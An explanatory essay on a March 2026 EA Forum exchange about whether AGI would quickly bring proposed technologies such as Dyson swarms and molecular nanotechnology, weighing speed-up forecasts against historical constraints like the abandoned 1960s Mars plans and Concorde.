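# Will the future after AGI be weird? Proposed technologies, practical constraints and present priorities

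## The disagreement and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically all the cognitive work that humans can do. People who expect AGI disagree about what it would bring. Some think that within a few years it would deliver technologies that scientists have described but nobody has built, such as machines that assemble objects molecule by molecule and power collectors that surround the Sun. Others think that cost, physics, logistics and slow institutions would hold many of these back, or at least make it impossible to know in advance which ones will come. Even people who agree about the technology disagree about whether the prospect of a very strange world should change what anyone does today.

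### The exchange of March 2026

All of this came up in one thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with one's time and money. From 23 to 29 March 2026, the EA Forum held its *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) on whether AGI that goes well for humans would also go well for animals. On the last day, Michael Dickens (2026) argued in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* that only two futures are plausible. In one, AI progress slows down, either because it reaches a natural limit or because humanity decides to stop until someone knows how to make AI safe. In the other, superintelligent AI makes the world radically weird, with Dyson spheres, molecular nanotechnology, digital minds, von Neumann probes and stranger things. Dickens did not think it plausible that AI would transform the world while factory farms carried on.

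He was answering people on his own side. Dickens wants animal advocates to succeed, and he thinks that many of them put AI in the same class as the steam engine or the internet. He quoted three texts:

- Xia and Taylor (2026), in *Request for Proposals for AI x Animals*, had offered grants from a pool of over $300,000 for work such as teaching charity staff to use AI. Dickens thought some of the projects reasonable but short-lived, since AI that surpasses human workers would make the training pointless.
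- Hannah McKay (2026), in *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI*, had gone through the obstacles to cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells without raising an animal. She saw no obvious way for AGI to reverse the farm lobbying behind legal bans on it. Dickens replied that he saw no obvious way for the politics of 2026 to keep any force after AGI.
- A Forum user called Bella (2026), in *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem*, had advised the movement to build up campaigners and policy experts for the day when cultivated meat arrives. AGI, Dickens answered, would be the better campaigner and would know more about policy.

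Each time, he complained that the writers treated AGI as something that speeds up research but leaves the rest of society unchanged, whereas he expects it to replace human labour and judgment in every field. McKay had anticipated part of this complaint. She wrote that she was not predicting which scenario would come about, and that most of her conclusions would fail if superintelligence followed soon after AGI.

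Two short comments appeared the next morning, 30 March. Chris Leong agreed that the future will be profoundly weird, but said it was an extra step to claim that it will be weird in a way that changes what animal advocates should do.

A user called titotal wrote that the future Dickens described is not particularly weird, and that it simply assumes superintelligence will create every proposed technology soon after AGI arrives. titotal expects a much less predictable future, and gave the example of someone in 1965, who would have been confused to hear that people now carry immensely powerful computers in their pockets but have never travelled beyond the Moon.

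Dickens wrote again that night and conceded that a person may reasonably find AI too unpredictable to plan around. But he argued that such a person should not then predict which technical problems AGI will solve. He objected to mixing confidence with caution by predicting that AGI will solve the technical problems of cultivated meat while assuming that the regulators will still be there. On 31 March a user called Hazo asked why the humans who live through these changes would stop wanting meat from farmed animals. The thread ended on 1 April.

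### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Some of the disagreement comes from the term AGI itself. According to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. Writers have set different thresholds for it ever since. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and complain that the criteria shift whenever AI masters another task. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, require only the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

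McKay used a scale from Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory, and counted its levels 2 to 4 as AGI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds: across most tasks, a system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults at level 2, the 90th at level 3 and the 99th at level 4, and it outperforms every human at level 5. McKay's analysis therefore excludes superhuman AI. A commenter under McKay's post, whose wording closely matches Dickens's, objected that the step from level 4 to level 5 would be short unless society chose to stop. The commenter added that the definition hardly matters, because AI that equals a 99th-percentile human would already put nearly everyone out of work if it were cheap and ran in unlimited copies, and politics as we know it would probably not survive that. So McKay and her critic would still disagree if they settled on one meaning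 of AGI. McKay thinks that rules and habits could persist for a while, for example if society insists that a human make the final decision, and her critic does not see how they could.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at practically all cognitive work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition of this kind among many rival ones. Genewein and colleagues set a more demanding standard, requiring the system to reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They write that even such a system would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would rearrange matter with nanobots, upload human brains or build Dyson spheres. Those examples overlap heavily with Dickens's list, and the researchers expressing this doubt take superintelligence seriously enough to map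 the routes to it.

Transformative AI is AI whose use changes economies and societies at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term describes an effect, so the AI need not be fully general. A commenter called Hodz accused Dickens of conflating transformative AI with AGI. Hodz suggested that AI might replace all programmers and help with most mathematical research, yet still be unable to do investigative journalism or laboratory work. Society would then have transformative AI without AGI. Dickens obscures this possibility by considering only two futures, so that his slowdown has to cover every outcome short of superintelligence. He replied that AI with such uneven abilities is conceivable but virtually impossible. He argued that programming and mathematics speed up AI development, so an AI that had mastered them would soon help produce one that could do the other jobs too. His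 division into two futures depends on that reply as much as on anything he says about nanotechnology, because without it a future between the two becomes plausible again.

### The technologies on the list

A Dyson sphere is a vast number of collectors around a star that capture much of its energy. "Dyson swarm" is the more exact name, because the collectors would orbit separately rather than form a solid shell. Less than a billionth of the Sun's output falls on Earth, so a swarm that caught even a small part of the rest would supply far more power than civilisation has ever used.

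Molecular nanotechnology is machinery that builds objects by placing molecules or atoms in chosen positions. In principle, it could turn cheap raw material into almost any stable structure with almost no flaws. Dickens relies on *Nanosystems*, a book by the engineer Eric Drexler, for the claim that physics allows this.

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether an AI or a copy of a human brain. Its owner, or the mind itself, could copy it exactly, pause it, move it to other hardware or run it faster than a brain.

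A von Neumann probe, or self-replicating probe, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from materials it finds. One launch could eventually send probes to a great many stars, because each probe that arrived would build and launch more. Dickens says we know such machines are possible because living things already copy themselves.

These are all proposed technologies, meaning that people have described them in print and think they are physically possible, but nobody has built one yet (unless some present AI systems already count as minds). An unforeseen technology is one that nobody has described.

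### Three meanings of "weird"

Dickens, Leong and titotal all used the word "weird" or rejected it, and they did not mean the same thing by it.

A weird future may be *unfamiliar*, meaning very different from today. *Within one hundred years the future is going to get very weird* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, uses the word this way. It predicts far more radical change than in the century since 1921, when people grew much richer but many basic structures of the world stayed broadly the same. A weird future may also be *unforeseeable*, meaning that nobody can describe it in detail beforehand, or *priority-changing*, meaning that knowing about it should alter what somebody does now.

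A future can be weird in one of these senses without being weird in the other. The Moon landing was unlike anything in history, but it was foreseen, since President Kennedy had announced the goal eight years earlier. The world of 2040 would be the opposite case if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Nobody can say who would hold office or which companies would be the largest, but a visitor from today would find most of it familiar.

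Priorities are only loosely connected to either. Marginal Revolution counts signs of life on other planets among the developments that could make the coming century strange. The discovery would astonish everyone, but a group that campaigns against cages for hens would keep the same plan. Leong's comment allows for this kind of case. Ordinary events, however, can overturn a plan. State bans are a familiar part of politics, but several American states have banned cultivated meat, and anyone who hopes to sell it there has to change their plans.

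titotal's comment looks odd until one notices which meaning is in play. titotal denies that Dickens's future is especially weird, and in the same few lines expects more surprise than Dickens seems to. Both statements hold together if "weird" means unforeseeable. The technologies Dickens names have been in print for decades, and a reader of old science fiction would recognise every one of them. If they all turned up soon after AGI, the world would be wildly unfamiliar, and it would also be the world that people had already imagined. titotal expects reality to follow the script less closely than that.

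The comment is a little unfair to Dickens. His list ends with things that nobody has conceived of, and he thinks it nearly impossible to say which strategies AGI would choose. He also does not put a date on everything he mentions. He gives a rough figure of five years for nanotechnology and self-replicating probes, based on how much faster AI would get through 500 years of research, and admits that it could be more or less. Both writers expect unforeseen technologies, but they disagree about how confidently one can predict the proposed ones. Dickens treats nanotechnology and the probes as the least that one can reasonably predict, with unimagined technologies in addition. titotal doubts that anyone can be so sure of any particular technology, because its shortcomings and the practical obstacles to it tend to emerge late.

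### Three questions and three views

The exchange leaves three questions open. How much will change after AGI, and how fast? Can anyone tell in advance which technologies will arrive? How should the answers affect what people do now?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A person can be sure of enormous change without knowing which machines will cause it. Leong accepted that the future will be profoundly weird and questioned only what follows from that. Another commenter, JamesÖz, went further, writing that advocates probably underrate how strange things might become, but that they may have little influence over what happens to animals in a very strange world, which is a reason to keep working on less strange futures.

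On the pace of change and the chance of foreseeing it, three views compete:

- The *rapid-arrival view*, to which Dickens is close, is that most or all proposed technologies will arrive within years of AGI.
- The *constraints view*, titotal's, is that costs, physical limits, logistics and the shortcomings of new inventions make it hard to foresee which technologies will arrive, and when.
- The *normal-technology view*, which Genewein and colleagues mention as a live alternative and credit to Narayanan and Kapoor, is that AI will change society at the pace of adoption and institutions, as electricity and the internet did.

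The constraints view and the normal-technology view both cast doubt on Dickens's timetable, but for different reasons. Someone who holds the constraints view can expect upheaval within a decade while declining to predict its form. The normal-technology view is a forecast about speed, so a run of sudden changes across society would be evidence against it, whichever technologies caused them.

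## The case that proposed technologies arrive within years of AGI

Dickens's figure of five years for nanotechnology and self-replicating probes comes from a short calculation. He did not lay it out as a formal argument, but it has four steps:

1. Known physics allows the technologies.
2. Human researchers would develop them within about 500 years.
3. AI that works at 100 times human speed does 500 years of work in about five.
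4. Nothing else holds the work up for long.

Some of the best support for these steps comes from writers who do not share his timetable.

### Physics allows the technologies

For molecular nanotechnology, Dickens relies on Drexler's *Nanosystems*. Drexler had no way to build the machines in the book, so he worked out from established physics what they could do, a method known as exploratory engineering. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) calls it "theoretical applied science", another of Drexler's names for it. Bostrom thinks it is arguably the best method for judging whether an imagined technology is feasible, though he accepts that it will sometimes fail to give a clear answer.

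Living things already replicate themselves, so showing that self-replication is possible requires no such calculation. A bacterium takes in matter and turns it into another bacterium, so no law of nature forbids a machine that copies itself. This is better evidence than any design on paper, but a probe would have to do more than a bacterium, which finds its nutrients ready-made and copies only itself. The probe would have to land on bare rock, extract metals and silicon, and manufacture electronics and engines. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the spread of such probes to the way life spread across a barren Earth, and finds no physical barrier to building them eventually.

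Holden Karnofsky argues in *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on the blog Cold Takes, that anyone who thinks copying a mind onto a computer is impossible must believe human brains are so special that no digital system could reproduce what they do. He calls that belief "wild" in its own way.

The physics is probably the safest part of the argument. But a machine that obeys the known laws of physics can still be too expensive to build or too hard to design, so Dickens needs a further reason to think anyone will ever have one.

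### Five hundred years of human research

Bostrom offers a general reason, which he calls the *technological completion conjecture*. He writes that humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" as long as "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease".

The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular machines. It would hold if humanity learned to make nearly flawless materials cheaply by a route Drexler never considered, even if his machines were never built. Other people sometimes state it more broadly. The EA Forum's short wiki entry *Technological completion conjecture* drops "important" and "basic" and extends the claim to every capability that physics allows.

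Bostrom is more cautious. He also gives a weaker version, in which humanity obtains most of the important capabilities, and describes two ways the strong version could be false. Some capability might be too difficult to reach even with endless effort, or people might never get round to developing a technology they could have developed, even though research continues. The condition that research continues could also fail, if civilisation gave it up too early. And having a capability doesn't mean that anyone will use it, since a society could know how to build a Dyson swarm and decide it doesn't need one.

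The conjecture also doesn't specify when technologies will arrive. Bostrom writes "eventually" and "in the long run", and his reasoning depends on having a lot of time. He expects even neglected technologies to arrive because general progress will one day make them so easy that a tiny effort is enough. That may be right over thousands of years, but it is little help in predicting what will exist five years after AGI.

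He does give a reason to think that the distant future could be easier to predict than the near future. We might not know where a traveller will be after one hour, but know that she will have reached her destination after five. Similarly, it may be easier to say what a civilisation could do at *technological maturity*, when it has practically every important capability that technology can provide, than to say which of those capabilities will come next. This argument supports Dickens's list, but it doesn't show when the technologies on it will arrive.

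The 500-year figure is his own addition. He regards it as an upper bound on how long humanity would need and does not calculate it, but Karnofsky also uses it when he imagines a "conservative" reader who believes that humanity will settle the galaxy but expects it to take much longer than Karnofsky does. Karnofsky points out that 500 years is about as long as the time since the Scientific Revolution began, and five to ten times as long as people have been building computers.

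Such comparisons make 500 years seem a generous estimate, but they do not rule out a longer wait. Karnofsky then imagines a reader who expects civilisations to collapse and rise again many times, so that the same technology takes 100,000 years. He also considers that it may never arrive, perhaps because mining robots and solar panels on other planets prove unworkable, or because opponents of the project stop its supporters.

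The argument does not depend much on exactly how many years human researchers would need. With a hundredfold speed-up, 1,000 years of research would take ten years, and 2,000 would take twenty. The argument fails at this step only if humans would need many thousands of years to develop the technologies, or would never develop them.

### A hundredfold speed-up

Dickens quotes a passage describing the same speed-up from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. Kokotajlo imagines millions, then billions, then trillions of broadly superhuman AIs that think and act at least 100 times faster than humans. To show what living beside them might feel like, he describes a typical person who lives in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time 100 times more slowly than everyone else. The five centuries feel like five years to this person, with about eight years of history passing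 in what feels like a month.

In the first year, England's official religion changes repeatedly, the Spanish Armada sails in September and English settlers found Jamestown around November. But daily life hardly changes, and in December the person still reads by candlelight and travels by horse.

The fourth year runs from 1820 to 1920. Railways appear in January and are widespread by February. The telegraph arrives in March, the telephone in July and electric light in August. The Wright brothers fly in November, and a month later the Great War kills several of the person's friends. By then the person has left the farm for a city and a factory job.

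The illustration conveys well how much can change in 500 years and how unevenly the change comes. Someone who judged the pace by the first year would not have foreseen what happened in the fourth. So if little happened in the months after AGI, we could not infer much from that about the following years.

Kokotajlo's story assumes the speed-up, so it isn't evidence that AI would cause one. Everything in England except the observer runs 100 times faster, including how quickly miners dig coal, workmen lay track, crops ripen and children grow up. AI would speed up thinking, but crops and children would still grow at their old pace unless the AI found a way around these delays.

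MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, allow for part of this. They imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening at its real pace while everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. A tenfold speed-up in technology would be like this for people who could not speed up with it. At Kokotajlo's hundredfold rate, they would be awake for ten minutes a day.

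The England story also has little to do with proposed technologies. Suppose a learned person in 1520 had listed future wonders, including human flight, gold from lead and a cure for old age. Flight took almost four centuries, nobody can make gold from lead profitably, and there is still no cure for old age. The railway and the telegraph, which did much more to change how people lived, would probably not have been on the list. The story is evidence that a great deal changes in 500 years, which is not quite the same as evidence that the technologies people hope for arrive.

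Dickens acknowledges that his five-year estimate is rough. In a footnote, he says it might take longer because some kinds of progress cannot run in parallel. It might also take less time, because AI would be smarter as well as faster, and because he thinks 500 years is already an upper bound.

Long chains of reasoning limit how much adding more AIs can help, but faster AIs can still finish them sooner. A hundred mathematicians cannot divide up a proof in which every line depends on the one before, but one mathematician who thinks 100 times faster can finish it 100 times sooner. Neither more AIs nor faster ones can shorten a step that takes a fixed amount of time, such as leaving a metal in salt water for a year to see whether it corrodes. Smarter AIs might avoid the wait if they could work out the answer from an experiment that somebody had already done. Dickens does not say how large any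 of these corrections are, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

### Whether anything else holds the work up

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in detail that obstacles outside the AI would not matter too much. They defend a tenfold speed-up, with a century of progress at the pace of the last hundred years happening in a decade, whereas Dickens defends a hundredfold speed-up.

They begin with research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort, measured by the number of human remote researchers it would take to contribute as much, grows 25-fold a year. Each year, the computing power available for running AI increases 2.5-fold, and better software lets the same computing power run ten times as many AIs of a given ability. The resulting growth of 2,400% a year is 600 times the human rate. This makes little difference while AI contributes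 only a small share of all research, but once AI does as much research as humans do, the total starts to grow at close to the AI rate.

However, ten times the progress takes far more than ten times the effort, because researchers working at the same time get in one another's way and discoveries get harder as a field advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard model of economic growth and find that total research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold over the decade, roughly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, AI developers can no longer scale up training, and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year. That is still a ten-million-fold increase in ten years, which produces more than 300 years of progress in the model.

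MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious assumptions do not support Dickens's forecast of 500 years of progress in five years. On those assumptions, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort produces somewhat more than 300 years of progress in ten years, before accounting for slow experiments. Dickens could fairly reply that their aggressive scenario, in which research effort grows a hundred-trillion-fold, would presumably produce much more progress, and that a faster researcher does not get in other people's way as an extra researcher does.

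They acknowledge that research takes more than thinking. It also requires physical work that takes time, such as running drug trials and building laboratories and pilot plants. To allow for this, they assume that a century of progress would need ten times as much research effort as their model implies, or about 10,000 times today's effort. Even their conservative scenario provides far more than that. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless people agree to slow AI down.

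The tenfold allowance is an assumption, based on the idea that more thinking can overcome every delay. There are some good reasons for optimism about that. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most useful experiments, get more out of old data, and use simulations in place of some laboratory work. A single AI could know many fields at expert level and spend thousands of human lifetimes on one problem.

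They also argue that overall progress is an average, so a few slow fields cannot hold it back. Even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress, the world could still get its century of progress from mathematics, computer science and biology done by simulation. This argument supports their claim much better than Dickens's, because nanotechnology and space probes have to be physically built and tested, and a decade of rapid progress in mathematics would not necessarily produce either.

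The rapid-arrival view depends on physical production speeding up as well as thinking, and its defenders expect robots to make this happen. Until now, machines have needed people to work alongside them, so a shortage of workers has always limited how much extra machines could add to output. If AI and skilful robots could replace almost all workers, they could mine raw materials, build factories and assemble more robots without waiting for human labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an "industrial explosion".

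They expect it to start slowly, because people would have to help build the first good robots, and in 2025 they judged general-purpose robots to be about as dextrous as a very drunk person. They think robots could then become cheap in the way solar panels did. Since 1976, the price of solar power per watt has fallen more than 200-fold, while the world's solar capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold.

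Ajeya Cotra has worked on AI forecasting since 2018. In an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, she said that AI will probably outperform the best human experts at every task that can be done remotely on a computer by the early 2030s. She imagines that "maybe within a year, maybe within a couple years" of that, such AIs could control enough machinery to run and repair the chip factories and gather the raw materials. She stressed that she is very unsure how hard this would be.

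This is the closest thing to direct support for Dickens's timetable, because Cotra is talking about physical work. But she expects an industry that can make more of itself in a year or two, which is different from nanotechnology or interstellar probes. She described a spectrum of opinion on such technologies, with some people expecting a sudden superintelligence to invent nanotechnology almost at once and others expecting equally extreme technology only after a series of intermediate stages. Robots that run chip factories seem much more like one of those stages.

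Cotra also explained why people on her side of the debate look to the distant past. Economies grew by perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, and the richest ones now grow by about 2%. On one account, growth sped up because more people had more ideas, which produced more food, which supported more people. AIs and robots that could make more AIs and robots would restart that loop without the wait for children to grow up. Her opponents give more weight to the last 150 years, when growth stayed near 2% despite electricity, television and computers. Both sides have historical evidence, but it doesn't show which period AI will resemble.

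*Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* accepts that regulation, politics and worries about jobs will slow AI down "for a while". It appears on Second Thoughts, a blog that usually argues that people overestimate what AI will do in the next few years. To show how the delay might end, the post describes a fictional scenario in which 10,000 advanced robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055, where they need no permits and put nobody out of work. Their number doubles every year, reaching 10 million by 2065, and then every six months, reaching ten trillion by 2075.

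The story shows that repeated doubling can quickly overcome an obstacle, but how quickly depends on how long each doubling takes. The number of robots doubles thirty times, which would take thirty years at one doubling a year. To finish in five years, the robots would have to double every two months. The story also starts after thirty years of AI-assisted progress in materials and other fields. It is a reason to think that practical barriers will not last forever, but it fits a wait of decades better than one of five years.

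### How far the other forecasts go

People often cite several other forecasts in support of a very fast future, but most are more modest than Dickens's or are about something else.

The most striking claim comes from the same interview with Cotra, who sees a "pretty good chance" that the world will change as much by 2050 as it has since people lived by hunting and gathering. She called this 10,000 years of progress instead of 25. Her figure can't be compared directly with Dickens's 500 years, because a "year of progress" means something different in each source. Technology hardly changed for most of the last 10,000 years, so they contain much less progress than 10,000 years at the modern pace would. MacAskill and Moorhouse count in years at the pace of the last century, while Kokotajlo's story includes the slow sixteenth century.

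Her date also matters, because if AI overtakes the experts in the early 2030s, a transformation by 2050 allows more than fifteen years for the remaining work. Someone could agree with all of this and still think Dickens's five years much too short.

Karnofsky describes the most advanced outcome. He argues that there is a good chance of a productivity explosion by 2100, which could quickly lead to a technologically mature civilisation. Such a civilisation could send spacecraft across the galaxy, mine other planets and run settlements on the power of their stars. He does not say how many years "quickly" means, and the dates he gives are for transformative AI itself. When he wrote the series in 2021, he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

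Much of his argument would hold even if the delay were long. On his timeline of the galaxy, which spans billions of years, the gap between his forecast and the 100,000-year one is less than a pixel wide. A delay that long would make this century matter less, but he would still think that people alive today live at an extraordinary moment. The same delay would defeat Dickens's argument, because he is telling animal advocates what to expect during their own careers.

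Some forecasts cover only certain fields. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI could speed up areas such as biology and medicine tenfold, according to Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency*. Those areas would then make a century of progress in a decade. Cotra and Piper write in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that once an AI laboratory has AI that can fully replace its staff, it could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and might develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. If they are right, superintelligence would follow AGI very quickly, but their forecast doesn't cover how long a superintelligence would need to build other technologies.

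Kokotajlo's forecasts are mostly about the effect on society. *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with several others, predicts that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did, in a passage quoted by the Forum user Manuel. In July 2026 he discussed a plan for deliberately slowing AI down. Under that plan, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, economic growth would still be "roughly doubling every year", and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Society would change radically even without technologies such as self-replicating probes.

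### Every technology, most of them, or enough of them

The argument depends most heavily on the claim that nothing else delays the work for long. The physics is fairly secure, and the 500 years could be wrong by a factor of two or three without changing the general picture. But if delays that AI cannot shorten made up even a tenth of the 500 years, they would take fifty years however fast the AI could think. The claim also rests mostly on forecasts about robots, simulations and factories that do not exist yet.

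On titotal's reading, Dickens claims that *every* proposed technology arrives soon after AGI. That claim is false if even one of them is infeasible, unaffordable, unwanted or long delayed. None of the forecasts above goes that far. Bostrom's conjecture is similarly sweeping, but it covers only important basic capabilities and has no deadline.

The claim that *most* of them arrive is easier to defend because it allows for some disappointments, and it is closer to what Dickens seems to believe. It still requires physical work to speed up in many fields at once, so it depends on the step about delays almost as much.

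The claim that *enough* technologies arrive to remake society is much easier to defend, because a few inventions might do it, and they need not be on anybody's list. Dickens thinks that AI no better than a 99th-percentile human would bring close to 100% unemployment, even without nanotechnology. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draws a similar distinction about the very long run, treating a complete transformation as easy to predict and the details as close to impossible. A person could therefore share titotal's doubts about the list and still expect the upheaval that Dickens expects.

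Most of what Dickens says to animal advocates depends only on this last claim. If society is going to be unrecognisable, a plan that assumes today's regulators and lobbyists is a bad one, whichever technologies cause the change. But he also writes that anyone who can build self-replicating probes can "trivially" make cultivated meat that grows itself and costs less than meat from animals. That claim depends on one particular technology arriving on time and being as good at making food as he imagines.

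## The case that constraints make the technological future hard to foresee

titotal's objection is about the gap between what people could build and what they do build. A machine that exists only on paper has no known faults, because nobody has tried to make it. The faults appear when engineers start work, somebody has to pay, and customers decide whether they want the result. In the comment under Dickens's post, titotal argued that such constraints are very hard to predict. A person from 1965 would have gone wrong in both directions, expecting too little of computers and too much of rockets.

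The 1965 example supports this objection only if even well-informed people could not have known what was coming. Surprise alone is not enough, since most inventions surprise most people.

### Pocket computers

Integrated circuits hold many electronic components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that these circuits would lead to home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer", as well as automatic controls for cars and "personal portable communications equipment".

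Moore based his prediction on cost. Adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper, until the chip becomes so complicated that too many come out faulty. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected that number to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much, and 65,000 by 1975. He had little data. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964.

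Moore also considered obstacles. He argued that tens of thousands of components would not overheat, because a flat chip has plenty of surface for cooling. He thought factories could make such chips reliably without new science: "Only the engineering effort is needed." He also considered when the chips would be worth making, since someone had to recover the cost of designing each one.

A reader of the article would have found today's phones astonishing but not baffling. Still, Moore did not foresee the phone itself. He listed the computer and the communicator separately, and he wasn't sure whether people would own a computer or only a terminal. He saw no reason for the yearly doubling to stop for at least ten years, and in 1975 he cut the rate to one doubling every two years. If the original rate had continued until 2023, the main chip in that year's iPhone Pro would have had about a billion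 times its actual 19 billion transistors.

Few people shared Moore's view at the time. In the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015), he recalled that people thought only the military could afford integrated circuits. So this half of titotal's example is true of most people in 1965, but not of Moore, who was best placed to know. This is only slightly encouraging for forecasters, because a layperson then had no easy way to pick out Moore's forecast from the others in print.

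### Crews on Mars

The space half of the example looks stronger because the leading experts were wrong there too. On 4 August 1969, two weeks after the first Moon landing, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun presented a plan for Mars to the Space Task Group, which advised President Nixon on what should follow the Apollo programme. His team prepared the plan in 30 days, according to NASA's *Manned Mars Landing* (1969).

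According to *Humans to Mars*, a history of such plans, two ships with six people each were to leave Earth orbit on 12 November 1981, reach Mars the following August and return in August 1983. A base for 50 people might follow in 1989. George Mueller, who ran crewed flight at NASA, told journalists that by 1979 more than 200 people would be working in space at once.

In September 1969, the Space Task Group concluded in *The Post-Apollo Space Program* that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years. The group thought even the fastest programme, with a launch in 1981, was technically achievable, but rejected it because it would cost far more than the government was likely to provide.

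NASA's spending had already fallen from a peak of almost $6 billion a year to about $4 billion, and its workforce, including contractors, from 420,000 people to about 190,000. The most ambitious option that the committee kept, with a launch in the mid-1980s, would have required $8–10 billion a year by 1980. The budgets went the other way, as these figures from *Humans to Mars* show:

| Fiscal year | NASA wanted | Outcome |
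|---|---|---|
| 1969 | $4.37 billion | $3.995 billion |
| 1970 | $4.7 billion | $3.75 billion |
| 1971 | $4.5 billion | $3.38 billion in Nixon's request to Congress |

In January 1970 NASA's head, Thomas Paine, announced that the production line for the Saturn V, the rocket that took crews to the Moon, would close permanently. In March President Nixon promised that Americans would "eventually" explore Mars, but set no date.

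Money was short partly because of the Vietnam War and partly because few people in power saw a reason to go to Mars. Senator J. William Fulbright thought Americans had gone to the Moon mainly to beat the Russians, which they had now done. A Gallup poll found 53% of Americans against a Mars mission and 39% in favour. Just before the Apollo 11 launch, the civil-rights leader Ralph Abernathy led demonstrators to Cape Canaveral to confront Paine, as *The Space Shuttle Decision* recounts. Pictures from two Mariner probes that summer also made life on Mars seem less likely, which removed much of the scientific reason to go.

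Some knowledge was also missing. A crew would have had to spend 500 to 600 days in space, and the Space Task Group wanted studies of how that would affect their bodies and minds. It also wanted more reliable life support, power supplies and engines. Engineers expected to solve these problems, but the money ran out before anyone could find out whether they were right. So missing knowledge didn't stop the mission, but we can't conclude that a fully funded NASA would have reached Mars in 1982.

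A crew left Earth orbit again within a week of titotal's comment. Strickland (2026), in *Artemis II astronauts break Apollo distance record on historic flyby*, counts nine Apollo missions that had done so, all by the end of 1972. Nobody did again for more than 53 years. On 6 April 2026 the four astronauts of Artemis II flew around the far side of the Moon and headed home without landing. In late June, Space Daily's *In April 2026, four Artemis II astronauts flew farther from Earth* (2026) still gave their greatest distance, 406,771 km, as the record for any human. Apollo 13 had reached 400,171 km in 1970, according to Live Science's *The Artemis II astronauts have just flown farther from Earth*, so people extended their reach by less than 2% in 56 years. Even at its closest, Mars is more than 130 times as far away as the Artemis II record, so titotal's remark still holds in substance.

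This outcome was hard for von Braun to foresee, but much less so for the officials who handled the money. In October 1968, nine months before the Moon landing, the Budget Bureau wrote that a crewed Mars landing would cost $40–100 billion and that the country had made no commitment to one. Several senators said much the same the following summer. Few people understood both the rockets and the budget, and the famous forecasts came from the engineers. Dickens has the same problem when he relies on *Nanosystems*, which is also an engineer's account of what people could build.

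Greater intelligence would have helped with some of these obstacles more than others. It could have closed the gaps in medicine and engineering, and it might have made the trip cheaper, though cutting the cost of spaceflight proved harder than expected. In 1970 Nixon's science advisers recommended a reusable shuttle, citing an estimate of $5 million a flight, about 1% of the cost of a Saturn V. NASA later put the average cost of a Space Shuttle launch at about $450 million, many times the estimate even after inflation. Better engineers might have avoided this. But they could not have given Nixon a reason to want a Mars landing, although he would have needed less of a reason if they had made it very cheap.

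The two halves of the 1965 example also differ in how the work was funded. Each generation of chips found buyers, whose money helped pay for the next. A Mars programme would have needed its only customer to keep paying for more than a decade before anyone landed. Forecasts of technologies that bring in money at each stage are probably safer. Dickens's list contains both kinds. A Dyson swarm could in principle repay its builders as each collector was added, but a nanofactory would be useless until it was finished.

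### The kinds of constraint

Money and politics are only some of the things that can keep a proposed technology from arriving. Each of these cases shows a different obstacle:

- *Physical limits.* In 1961 the engineer G. Harry Stine extended the curve of the fastest vehicles in history and found that people would pass the speed of light by 1982. No effort or ingenuity can carry a vehicle past that limit, so far as physicists know.
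- *Engineering flaws.* NASA's Kiwi-B nuclear rocket engine failed in three ground tests in 1961 and 1962, and in the first it blew bits of melting uranium fuel out of its nozzle. A fourth test, in August 1963, confirmed that the flow of hydrogen was shaking the reactor core apart. The repair was relatively easy.
- *Cost.* Concorde worked well and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. But it burned so much fuel for so few passengers that only 14 entered airline service, and the last one retired in 2003.
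- *Lack of demand.* AT&T launched its Picturephone service in Pittsburgh in 1970 and never attracted more than a few hundred subscribers. Video calls became common decades later, once they cost almost nothing and everybody had someone to call.
- *Supply.* A Saturn V was supposed to lift the nuclear engine into space. When the production line closed, the engine had no way to get there, although it had run for an hour without trouble in December 1967.
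- *Regulation.* In 1973 American regulators banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, however quietly they did it. That shut Concorde's successors out of the most obvious market for them.

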